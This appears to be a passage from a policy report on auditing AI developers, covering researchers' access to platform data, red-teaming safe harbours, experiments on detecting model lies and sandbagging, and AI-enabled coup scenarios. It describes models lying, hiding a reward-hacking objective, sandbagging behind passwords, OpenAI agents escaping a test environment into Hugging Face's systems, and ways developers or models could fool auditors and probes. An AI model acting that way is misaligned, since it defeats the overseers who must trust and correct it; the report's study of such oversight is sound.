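If a developer uses a model only internally, an auditor can't compare the audited copy with a public product, because there isn't one. The model's tasks, tools and permissions may exist only on the company's network, and the company keeps the records of the model's work. Volkswagen would have been in a similar position if it had driven its diesels only on a private track and decided when visitors could come.

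Outsiders can sometimes see how a model behaves without the company's help. Hugging Face's logs recorded what OpenAI's agents did on its systems, but only because the agents had broken in. An internal model that wrote flawed safety tests, or hid its mistakes from the researchers it worked for, might leave no trace outside the company.

Embedded evaluators can get closer to seeing real use by reading transcripts of the model's work, but the company still supplies the transcripts. They could learn more with an ordinary employee's account, which would let them test the model on tasks that look like everyone else's. The West Virginia engineers did something similar when they drove the cars as an owner might. But the developer would still have to grant the account and would decide which models the evaluators could use with it.

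## Researchers who test without the company's permission

An outsider who rents a car or opens an ordinary chatbot account can start testing it without asking the company that makes it. The company doesn't choose the questions and has no contract that lets it redact the report. But a company that runs an online service can close the tester's account in seconds, whereas a carmaker can't easily stop people from driving its cars. Social media companies have been cutting off researchers for longer than AI companies have, and they most often cite privacy as the reason.

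### What social media companies shut down

Researchers at New York University built Ad Observer, a browser extension that Facebook users could install to record which political ads they saw and how advertisers had targeted them. This let the researchers collect evidence without relying on Facebook to supply it. The Verge's *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’* (2021) notes that the researchers' work had shown that Facebook sometimes failed to label political ads.

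On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, apps and pages. According to Edelman (2021), in *Facebook’s Reason for Banning Researchers Doesn’t Hold Up*, the company said it wanted to stop unauthorized scraping (the automated copying of data from web pages) and to protect privacy as a Federal Trade Commission order required. It also said it had tried for months to give the team the data in a form that protected privacy.

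Facebook had reason to be nervous, since it had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a developer collected users' data and claimed it was for research. But Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had audited the extension and said that Facebook's privacy claims "simply do not hold water". Tech Policy Press pointed out that the people whose data the extension collected without consent were advertisers, whose ads were already public.

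Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, said the suspension came hours after the team told Facebook that they were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol. Facebook had warned the team repeatedly, so the timing doesn't prove a motive. By her account in Flux (2021), the suspension also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project, and disrupted work on vaccine misinformation.

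Three years later, less than three months before a US presidential election, Facebook's owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track how posts spread. CrowdTangle told its users that the closure would free resources for a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which would meet new legal requirements and Meta's privacy and security standards. Tens of thousands of people had had access to CrowdTangle. According to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*, Meta had reportedly let only "several hundred" researchers into the replacement, and journalists at commercial news organizations could not apply unless they worked with a researcher, so most journalists lost access to the data.

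X, formerly Twitter, withdrew academics' free access to its data in 2023. It later referred researchers whose applications it rejected to paid access. X cited data protection and confidentiality when it refused researchers, but it sold equivalent access to anyone for $5,000 a month. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) argue in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that data on sale to any customer can hardly be too sensitive for vetted researchers. This comparison is a useful test of a privacy objection, but only where the company sells the data.

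X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had criticized it for leaving disinformation on the platform. X claimed the group had broken the platform's terms of service by scraping posts for its research. A federal judge in California dismissed the claims in March 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the case with three civil liberties groups, argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism. Defending against even a failed lawsuit takes a small organization time and lawyers, and other groups may decide to study a company that doesn't sue.

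### Outside red-teamers of AI services

AI companies have more control over outside researchers than social media companies do. Social media researchers can read many of other people's posts, but only the user who asked can see a chatbot's answers, and the leading services usually require an account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies could repeat the history of social media with this greater control.

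The first obstacle is the terms of use. The major developers' terms prohibited users from getting around a model's safeguards or making it produce hateful or abusive material, which is most of what a red-teamer does. A company could close a researcher's account for this without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. It did not refund suspended users, and it blocked their credit cards and email addresses, so they could not easily open new accounts.

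In the United States, researchers also risk lawsuits. A company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers access to a computer without authorization, or under a section of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. It isn't clear how either applies to someone who gets around a chatbot's safeguards with prompts. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

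Longpre and colleagues asked other researchers how they dealt with these risks. Some waited to see what happened to whoever went first. Others chose milder attacks or shared their findings only with friends. Many worked on Meta's Llama models because they could download the weights and had no account to lose. These answers suggest that fear of suspension steers researchers away from the most serious flaws and the most closely guarded models. They come from informal conversations and leave out people who had given up on such research, so they may understate the problem.

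Rate limits and unannounced updates can weaken a test even when the company doesn't ban any accounts. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A researcher would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the company allows 1,000 a day, that takes a month, and the company may change the model in the second week. Even if no dangerous advice appeared, the researcher would not have tested either version enough. The researcher also can't tell whether the model declined to answer or a separate filter stopped it, so a company could hide a dangerous model behind a filter that it later loosens.

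### Safe harbours that companies grant

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to sue. It would treat the research as authorized under the computer fraud law and waive any terms of use that forbid it. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts, let suspended researchers appeal, and reinstate those it had suspended wrongly.

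In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and stop if they came across other people's data. They would also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company's promises would protect researchers from its own lawsuits but not from criminal charges, which only a government can rule out.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The legal promise deals with this quite well, because a court can look afterwards at what the person did, and anyone who broke the rules loses the protection. Account suspensions are harder to handle this way, because a company that sees someone extracting instructions for a weapon has to decide immediately whether to cut them off. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan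 had already acted as such an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues concede that a company could undermine the arrangement by accepting only a few partners or excluding its critics.

Some companies already had safe harbours in early 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into somebody else's account. Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered the removal of this discretion the most important condition, because a company could use it to withdraw protection from research that embarrassed it. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety and to "model vulnerability research", though it remained unclear which activities this covered.

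In 2025 Longpre and others followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which is about what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include legal safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. The shared system matters because a trick that defeats one model often defeats others.

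Company safe harbours are useful when a developer wants to hear about flaws, but an adversarial developer could make the same promise and withdraw it when the findings became serious. A company's attitude can change quickly, as Meta's did towards CrowdTangle. Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Engadget that Facebook employees had trained her team to use the tool and were "very enthusiastic about academics using it". Withdrawing a published promise is at least visible to the public, but a company can also leave the promise in place and suspend people under another rule.

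A statutory safe harbour would be more secure because the company could not revoke it. The law could bar lawsuits against good-faith testers and perhaps penalize companies that suspend them. Testers would still see only what other customers see, and the next section discusses how much deception they could miss as a result. To go beyond customer access, the law has to require companies to hand over information or access.

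### A legal right to platform data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act does this for online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(12), in force since 2023, they apply directly to the company for data that is publicly accessible on its service. Under Article 40(4), in full effect since October 2025, they can request internal data. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that a national regulator vets the researchers and then makes the request for them. Coimisiún na Meán handles most of the large American platforms. Both routes are open only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public security.

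In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, and €40 million of that was for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the decision. For the first five months X had no procedure for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of them. Three employees worked on applications part-time, and X sometimes took more than a month to reply but demanded answers from applicants within two weeks. It also turned away researchers outside the EU, citing data protection. The Commission replied that the act doesn't require researchers to live in the EU, and that X has to make sure any transfer of data abroad is lawful.

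Some of this looks more like neglect than a plan to obstruct research. The difference matters less when there is a legal duty, because X owed researchers the data either way.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry it out.

| What the Commission found | What X has promised | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| X read the rules on who qualifies too narrowly | New screening, so that it does not exclude eligible researchers "in error" | What the new screening will ask for |
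| It handled applications slowly and badly | Much shorter processing and fewer unnecessary questions | How long an application may take |
| It gave researchers too little data | Free access to "appropriate volumes" | What counts as appropriate |
| Its terms banned scraping | Terms stating that they do not forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data | Whether X will block scrapers by technical means |

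An outside auditor will check the changes. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the EU's board of national regulators considered the audit measures insufficient, and therefore the whole plan as well. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points. Bekavac and Palmieri note that, in a separate set of audits under the act, X replaced the auditor that had written the only critical report in the first round. The Gujarat trial addressed the same weakness, that companies choose their own auditors, by assigning auditors at random.

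X may also be stalling. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) worries that X made these promises only to avoid daily penalties. He cites a tracker of researchers' correspondence with platforms, in which X had not granted any applicant direct access. X is trying to have the fine overturned, and the US government has said it will join the case.

Researchers can also go to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, wanted X's data for a study of Hungary's election on 12 April 2026. On 17 February, a Berlin appeals court ordered X to provide public data without quotas until the end of June. The court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce where they are based, so they don't have to sue in Ireland (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The group had lost an earlier case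 about elections in Germany because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. A company can therefore still win by delaying, particularly when the research is about an event with a fixed date.

The route to internal data has produced much less. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, and that a Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained any data. One team, with two members who had taken part in a pilot of the process, applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened. The team recounts in *If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) that the Irish regulator refused its application almost four months later, on five of seven criteria. Researchers who take this route still need permission, but from a regulator, which has less reason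 than the company to fear their findings. Strict vetting does protect users' private data, and a new procedure is bound to start slowly.

### What a right of access leaves out

A company can obey an order to provide data and still leave out the parts that matter. Bekavac and Palmieri tested this on Instagram and TikTok, whose research interfaces are the most developed. During the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, they ran accounts that posed as ordinary users and recorded every post the platforms recommended to them. They then requested the same posts through the official interfaces.

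Instagram's interface excluded 49.35% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and the rate was roughly double for political posts. TikTok also sent 186 pieces of information with each post to a user's browser but gave researchers only 32. The missing ones included labels showing how the platform had moderated a post or limited its spread. So researchers could study users' behavior much better than the companies' behavior.

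Bekavac and Palmieri found these gaps only because they had collected their own copy of what users saw. That copy served the same purpose as the second source in the fairness audits that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied. X's promise on scraping may therefore matter more than its promise of free access. At a meeting in Paris in November, the Commission's Victor Alamercery acknowledged that researchers have to cross-check what platforms give them, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. He was speaking about internal data, which outsiders usually can't collect themselves.

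Article 40 will soon cover an AI company. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The extra duties apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that researchers will then have a right to access whatever is public on ChatGPT's interface, and that vetted researchers can request internal data. The designation is based on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, and it isn't settled how far the duties extend to ordinary conversations.

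The right to public data may be worth less for ChatGPT than for social media, because ChatGPT writes each answer for one user, while X holds billions of public posts that a researcher can collect. A red-teamer mostly needs permission to ask forbidden questions many times without losing the account, and a right to data doesn't clearly include that. Requesting internal data could be more useful, for example to study how ChatGPT chooses its sources or responds to users in distress. But a request has to concern a risk from the service that people in the EU use. An unreleased research model like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face is not part of that service, so a researcher would probably have no right to request data about it.

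## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs to detect deception

Researchers with an ordinary account, or with a legal right to public data, can see what a model writes but not how it arrived at the answer. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that auditors need deeper access. Companies resist because this can expose trade secrets. Both sides would benefit from knowing how much each extra level of access improves an audit, and whether something companies mind less, such as more queries, could improve it as much. Several recent experiments bear on these questions, though none tested a developer that gives auditors a different model from the one it uses.

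### Goyal, Cen and Ho's comparison

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published an experiment that simultaneously varied an auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries, and computing capacity. They replaced human auditors with probes, small neural networks that learn an audit task from labelled examples. Each probe saw only what an auditor would see at a given level of access. The probe's size, measured in adjustable parameters, represented the auditor's computing capacity.

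A neural network computes its answer in a series of layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the answer. Higher levels added the model's confidence score or word probabilities, then its hidden layers, from the one nearest the output back towards the input.

For access level *ℓ*, *n* queries and probe size *p*, let *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*) be the best score that any of their probes reached. An auditor can trade access for queries wherever

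*P*(less access, more queries) = *P*(more access, fewer queries).

If no number of extra queries makes the two sides equal, the auditor has to have the access.

### Estimating a fairness gap

For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, which gave a yes-or-no answer from five inputs. One input recorded which of two groups a person belonged to. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap, which is the difference between the two groups' average results:

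Δ = |E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 0]|

With a reasonably large probe, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to all the hidden layers cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor who has enough answers already has the necessary information.

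### Detecting swapped answers

The second task involved a developer who cheats. Suppose an auditor asks what the model decides about a particular loan applicant. The developer runs the model on a similar applicant who gets the opposite decision, and reports that decision as the first applicant's. Goyal and colleagues simulated such swaps with 1,500 small classifiers and trained the probe to tell swapped answers from honest ones.

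The experiments measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen swapped answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

When the probe had access to only the yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, adding the model's confidence score raised the result by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The average with full access was about 0.69, a modest score partly because it includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than chance. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, while larger probes rarely helped.

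Access mattered most here because the swapped answer was a real answer from the real model, and a "yes" looks the same whichever applicant it was for. To detect a swap from the answers alone, the probe would have had to learn the model well enough to predict its decisions. The early layers still carry a good deal of information about the input, so the probe could detect that they did not match the applicant the auditor had asked about. A swap like this also undermines the argument in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box results are faithful to how the system behaves.

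The amount of access needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In the main experiment, the developer picked a substitute case in which the model was similarly confident. In a cruder version, the developer took the nearest case with the opposite answer. The model's confidence in those cases tended to be unusually low, so auditors could catch nearly all of them from the confidence score alone. A level of access that catches today's cheating may therefore be insufficient once developers know what auditors look at.

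### Detecting lies by language models

The third task used four language models with public weights: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and had to classify the reply as a lie or not.

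The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe could see | After 100 transcripts | After 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

One hidden layer provided most of the benefit, and the other five added little. If this held more widely, it could help negotiations, because a company could supply the signals from a single layer without handing over its weights, and the auditor would lose very little.

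Whether more transcripts could make up for a lack of hidden-layer access depended on the model. On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.92, against 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without any. The difference was larger for Qwen, at 0.98 against 0.88. The two were level at 0.93 for Gemma, and for Mistral the 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers did better, at 0.88 against 0.85. More transcripts would therefore have been a reasonable substitute for a hidden layer with Mistral but not with Qwen, and an auditor would have needed hidden-layer access already to know this.

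The scores also depended heavily on the kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knew an answer after the user mentioned a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models deliberately chose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, the probes did no better than chance on Llama and Mistral. More access sometimes lowered the score. In the multiple-choice setting, the probes scored 0.57 on Llama with word probabilities and 0.49 with every layer, probably because the extra signals had let them specialize in the lies they were trained on.

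The 0.67 is probably the more relevant number for an auditor of a deceptive company, because nobody will supply labelled examples of the lies the company's model tells. Goyal and colleagues also caution that they studied only three tasks. Two used classifiers with a few dozen neurons, and the third used a benchmark in which most of the lies were told because a prompt ordered them. The result about swapped answers is a good illustration of why access matters against manipulation, but it gives little evidence of how much access an auditor of a leading language model would need.

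### The search for a hidden objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking (earning high scores in ways its developers did not intend) and then to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues add that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send queries.

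This game is good evidence that auditors need deep access, though people often cite it as proof. It involved one model and only one team without deep access, and that team might have failed for other reasons. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. It did not test for false alarms, because it included no innocent models made to look suspicious. Unlike an auditor who knows that a model is guilty, a real auditor can't just keep looking until something turns up and has to decide when to stop.

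Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could chat with the same model, analyse data and examine its internals. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They used more computing to get more from the same access, which Goyal and colleagues mostly could not do with their small probes.

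### A game with a hostile developer

Of the later games, the one in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an adversarial developer. Researchers ran it at Britain's AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do during a test. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors.

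The auditors, a "blue team" of three or four people, had the models' weights and 160 person-hours, about a working week each. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal signals, but could not train the models. They judged one of the five models correctly. They were at least 90% confident that each of the three non-sandbagging models was sandbagging, and they wrote that only Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, was fit to deploy.

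The auditors then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. A single worked example of a test question brought out Cedar's real ability, and their confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. But they also lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger, Oak, and finished with two right out of five. Later analysis suggested that the same technique would probably have exposed Oak on the hacking challenges where it was sandbagging, but the team had run out of time to try it.

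So the auditors had deep access throughout and still did worse than chance. Their detectors of internal signals had been roughly right in the first round, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Training was more useful, although it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, since it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. This may not matter much for a safety test, because a regulator who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack needs to know its real ability, whatever the reason it did badly the first time. But that reason matters a great deal for an accusation against a company.

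In January 2026, Anthropic reported an easier game in which a human auditor working with an AI agent examined three models that sabotaged their users' work and two that did not. The auditor caught all three saboteurs, which had not been trained to hide, and raised no false alarms. The two games differed in other ways too, but the contrast fits the distinction between error and fraud, because current methods can find bad behaviour that nobody has tried to conceal.

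### When looking inside doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the largest comparison of auditing tools so far. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 using 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests and giving Anthropic's researchers only good news. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. The scoring was generous, since the agent could name ten suspected behaviours per attempt and succeeded if one of them was right.

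The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools raised this to between 52% and 58% by using a second AI model to write many varied prompts, for instance by starting the audited model's answer for it or getting it to write the user's side of the conversation. None of these tools looked inside the audited model. Tools that read or altered internal signals helped a little on the models that were easiest to audit and did slightly more harm than good on those that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained hardest not to confess. One tool, which altered the internal signals to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22% because the model then confessed to faults it did not have and the agent investigated them.

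The "black-box" methods here include some that ordinary chatbot customers usually can't use, such as making the model write the user's next message or continue raw text outside the chat format. An auditor would still need the company to switch those features on, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Casper and colleagues. The result also depends on the agent, a small model with a fixed budget of words. An expert with weeks to study one model might get much more out of its internals. The sandbagging game suggests that a week's work by a small team isn't enough, so it is hard to say how long would be.

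Access to materials outside the model can also help an auditor. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI auditor the system prompts, tool definitions and code that developers use in real work. This raised a measure of how closely its tests resembled real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tested models cheated about as often as before, so in this case the more realistic tests did not reveal hidden misconduct. Realistic tests would matter more for a model that, like Volkswagen's diesels, behaves well only when it recognizes a test. But the company also has to supply these materials, and a company that wanted its model to recognize the audit could supply outdated ones.

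### Whether the evidence is real

In each of these experiments, the evidence came from the model being audited. Even the developer who swapped answers in Goyal and colleagues' second task reported that model's real results, but for a different input. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to hide its objective, but they gave the auditors its real weights and training data. Taylor and colleagues say that their red team represents a malicious developer, and it did choose the tests and build the decoys, but it worked under restrictions that a real adversarial developer would not face. It had to hand over the models it had actually trained, with every prompt visible, and a referee enforced the rules. It also wasn't allowed to train its models to fool detectors of internal signals, although earlier research had shown that this is possible.

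Except for the swapped answers, the experiments therefore show how well auditors can catch a deceptive *model* when its developer is honest. Deceptive models are a real problem and may become common. Developers worry about them too, and an honest developer has good reason to give auditors what they need. But a deceptive *developer* can interfere with each kind of evidence, though some kinds are easier to protect than others.

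An auditor who has the weights and runs them on an independent computer is in the strongest position. The auditor then produces the internal signals, so the developer can't alter them. The auditor still needs to know whether the company really uses this model. Outsiders can sometimes check that for a public product, as they did with Llama 4, but they have nothing to compare an internal model with.

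The auditor has less protection if the company runs the model and sends the signals. Goyal and colleagues point out that faking many layers convincingly is harder than changing one answer, and an auditor can look for inconsistencies across many samples. This argument holds against a developer who tampers with answers one at a time, but not against one who runs a better-behaved model for the audit. The layers would then be consistent with each other because they would be the true internals of a real model, and asking for more of them would only give the auditor more detail about the wrong model. The fairness audits that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied had the same weakness.

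Training data is probably the easiest to falsify, since the developer can leave documents out. A developer that had deliberately given its model a hidden objective would start by removing the documents that taught that objective, and an auditor would see only ordinary text in the rest.

Even genuine evidence has limits, since theoretical work shows that some planted behaviour may escape even full inspection.

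### What deeper access is worth when companies may cheat

Deeper access and authentic evidence improve an audit in different ways, and a calculation like the one for certificates shows how they interact. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 companies are unsafe and that a safe company passes 95% of the time. When the evidence is real, a shallow audit catches 60% of unsafe companies and a deep one catches 95%. An unsafe company that substitutes false evidence passes as often as a safe one. The table shows the chance that a passing company is unsafe.

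| | All evidence is real | Half of the unsafe companies substitute false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow audit | 15% | 23% |
| Deep audit | 2% | 18% |

If all the evidence is real, deeper access cuts the remaining risk from 15% to 2%. If half of the unsafe companies cheat, it cuts the risk only from 23% to 18%. Even a perfect audit would leave the risk at about 18%, because nearly all of the unsafe companies that still pass are the ones that cheated. In this example, a shallow audit of authentic evidence leaves less risk than a deep audit of evidence that companies may have replaced.

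The numbers are invented, and they slightly understate the case for deep audits, because a company that has to falsify weights, data and documents has more chances to make a mistake than one that only has to falsify answers, and more of its employees would have to know. Even so, they suggest that auditors shouldn't use all their bargaining power to get deeper access. An evaluator who can have either six hidden layers on the developer's servers or one layer from a model whose identity a third party can confirm should probably choose the one layer, because the other five added about 0.01 in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection test.

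## When the threat is the company's own leadership

Someone at a developer might order staff to swap in a better-behaved model during an audit. The motive may be commercial, such as meeting a release date or ranking higher on a leaderboard, and a more senior person might stop it. That check fails if the most senior people mean harm, because they decide what auditors see and what the company's safety rules say, and they can dismiss employees who object.

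### How a few people could seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes this danger in detail. Its first author, Tom Davidson, is a senior research fellow at the research institute Forethought. He previously worked on how fast AI might improve, according to Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The paper is about future systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development. It covers the threat from heads of state and generals as well as company executives, and makes no accusations against particular people.

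The argument's first premise is that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help a leader seize power. Anyone who tries to seize a state illegally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails, as it did in Moscow in August 1991, when elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose staff are AI systems that obey one person no longer needs their cooperation. In an AI company, the people who could refuse include the engineer asked to switch off a monitor and the researcher asked to sign a misleading safety report.

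The second premise is that a developer's leaders could give a model a concealed loyalty, so that it serves them while appearing to serve its customers. If the model passed the usual tests, governments, armies and other companies might buy it as a normal product. Models also increasingly help to build their successors, so the loyalty might pass from one generation to the next without anyone arranging it again.

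Third, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could draw on the equivalent of an enormous expert staff, while their opponents, possibly including their own government, had older systems or none. Even a short lead could matter if AI is speeding up AI research.

A plot wouldn't need all three. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that stop models from helping with a coup no matter who gives the order, audits for concealed loyalties, and sharing the most capable systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to oversee developers more closely and to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. As in all the cases so far, the measures for developers are weak because the people they are meant to restrain would have to agree to them.

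### Objections to the argument

Leaders plotting a coup would have to rely on AI that nobody had used for that purpose. OpenAI could not keep its agents inside a test environment in July, and a leader with that little control over the company's systems is badly placed to run a coup with them. This is a good reason to expect an early attempt to fail, but a failed attempt could still be a disaster. The plotters would have to trust the AI with a great deal while keeping the number of people overseeing it small to preserve secrecy, so they might end up handing power to the AI.

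Competition also makes a takeover harder. Several companies now train models of similar ability, so a government could use one company's system to check another's. This stops working if one developer gets far ahead, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

Another objection is that building a concealed loyalty would take a team of specialists, and any of them might talk. This is probably the strongest protection at present, but it weakens as AI takes over most of a company's research, because fewer people need to know. Nobody could rely on an audit to find the loyalty afterwards either, given how badly the auditors did in the British sandbagging game.

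The remedies also carry risks. Sharing the most capable systems more widely gives thieves and terrorists more ways to reach them. Closer government control might only shift the danger to the government, since a head of state could be the one plotting.

There is no historical record for estimating how likely any of this is. But overseers can want a check that would still work if a company's leaders were plotting, without believing that they are. Financial auditors likewise check for management fraud, although most managers are honest.

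The idea has also gained support from inside the industry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei listed AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, and acknowledged that this was awkward to say as the head of one. He suggested that companies publicly promise not to do certain things, such as letting one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

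In the same month, Anthropic published a new constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares Claude to the many people whose cooperation a power grab has traditionally required. This directly answers the first premise, since AI staff could then refuse as human staff can. But Anthropic writes the constitution and does the training. The constitution also covers only mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic says it has some specialized models that don't fully fit it. Plotters would presumably use a model that had not been trained to refuse them.

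### Whom the safety frameworks guard against

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which state what dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The table compares three of these frameworks by the source of the danger.

| Framework | Outsiders | The model | The company's executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | People seeking chemical or biological weapons, and thieves who want the weights | Sabotage by a model with access to important work | No threshold of their own |
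| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | People seeking biological or chemical weapons, and hackers | Self-improvement, and research on models that undermine safeguards | None |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | People seeking weapons of mass destruction, hackers and manipulators | Models that might work against human control | None |

All three frameworks guard against outsiders and, to differing degrees, against the model. Executives appear in them mainly as decision-makers. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether to release a model, though a board committee can reverse it.

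The frameworks usually treat insiders as people who might steal a model. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed even this by excluding sophisticated insiders from the security standard it applied to its most capable models at the time. Security designed to prevent theft of the weights doesn't stop an executive who uses a model on the company's own computers with the company's own permissions, because that executive isn't stealing anything.

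Anthropic's policy comes closest to addressing the threat of a coup. It includes a threshold for AI that could automate research in fields where fast progress might upset the global balance of power. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of its most important development work and have AI search them for worrying conduct by people as well as models. Such records could expose an executive's misconduct if the alerts go to someone the executive can't fire.

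Boards can restrain executives, and companies could reasonably argue that this is the board's job. But boards depend on management for most of what they know, and they may be unable to enforce their decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

### Models that never reach the public

Outsiders have mostly checked models just before their public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that other industries test products before release when the main risk is to the consumer, as with cars and children's toys. A model used only inside the company that trained it has no consumers, but it can still do harm.

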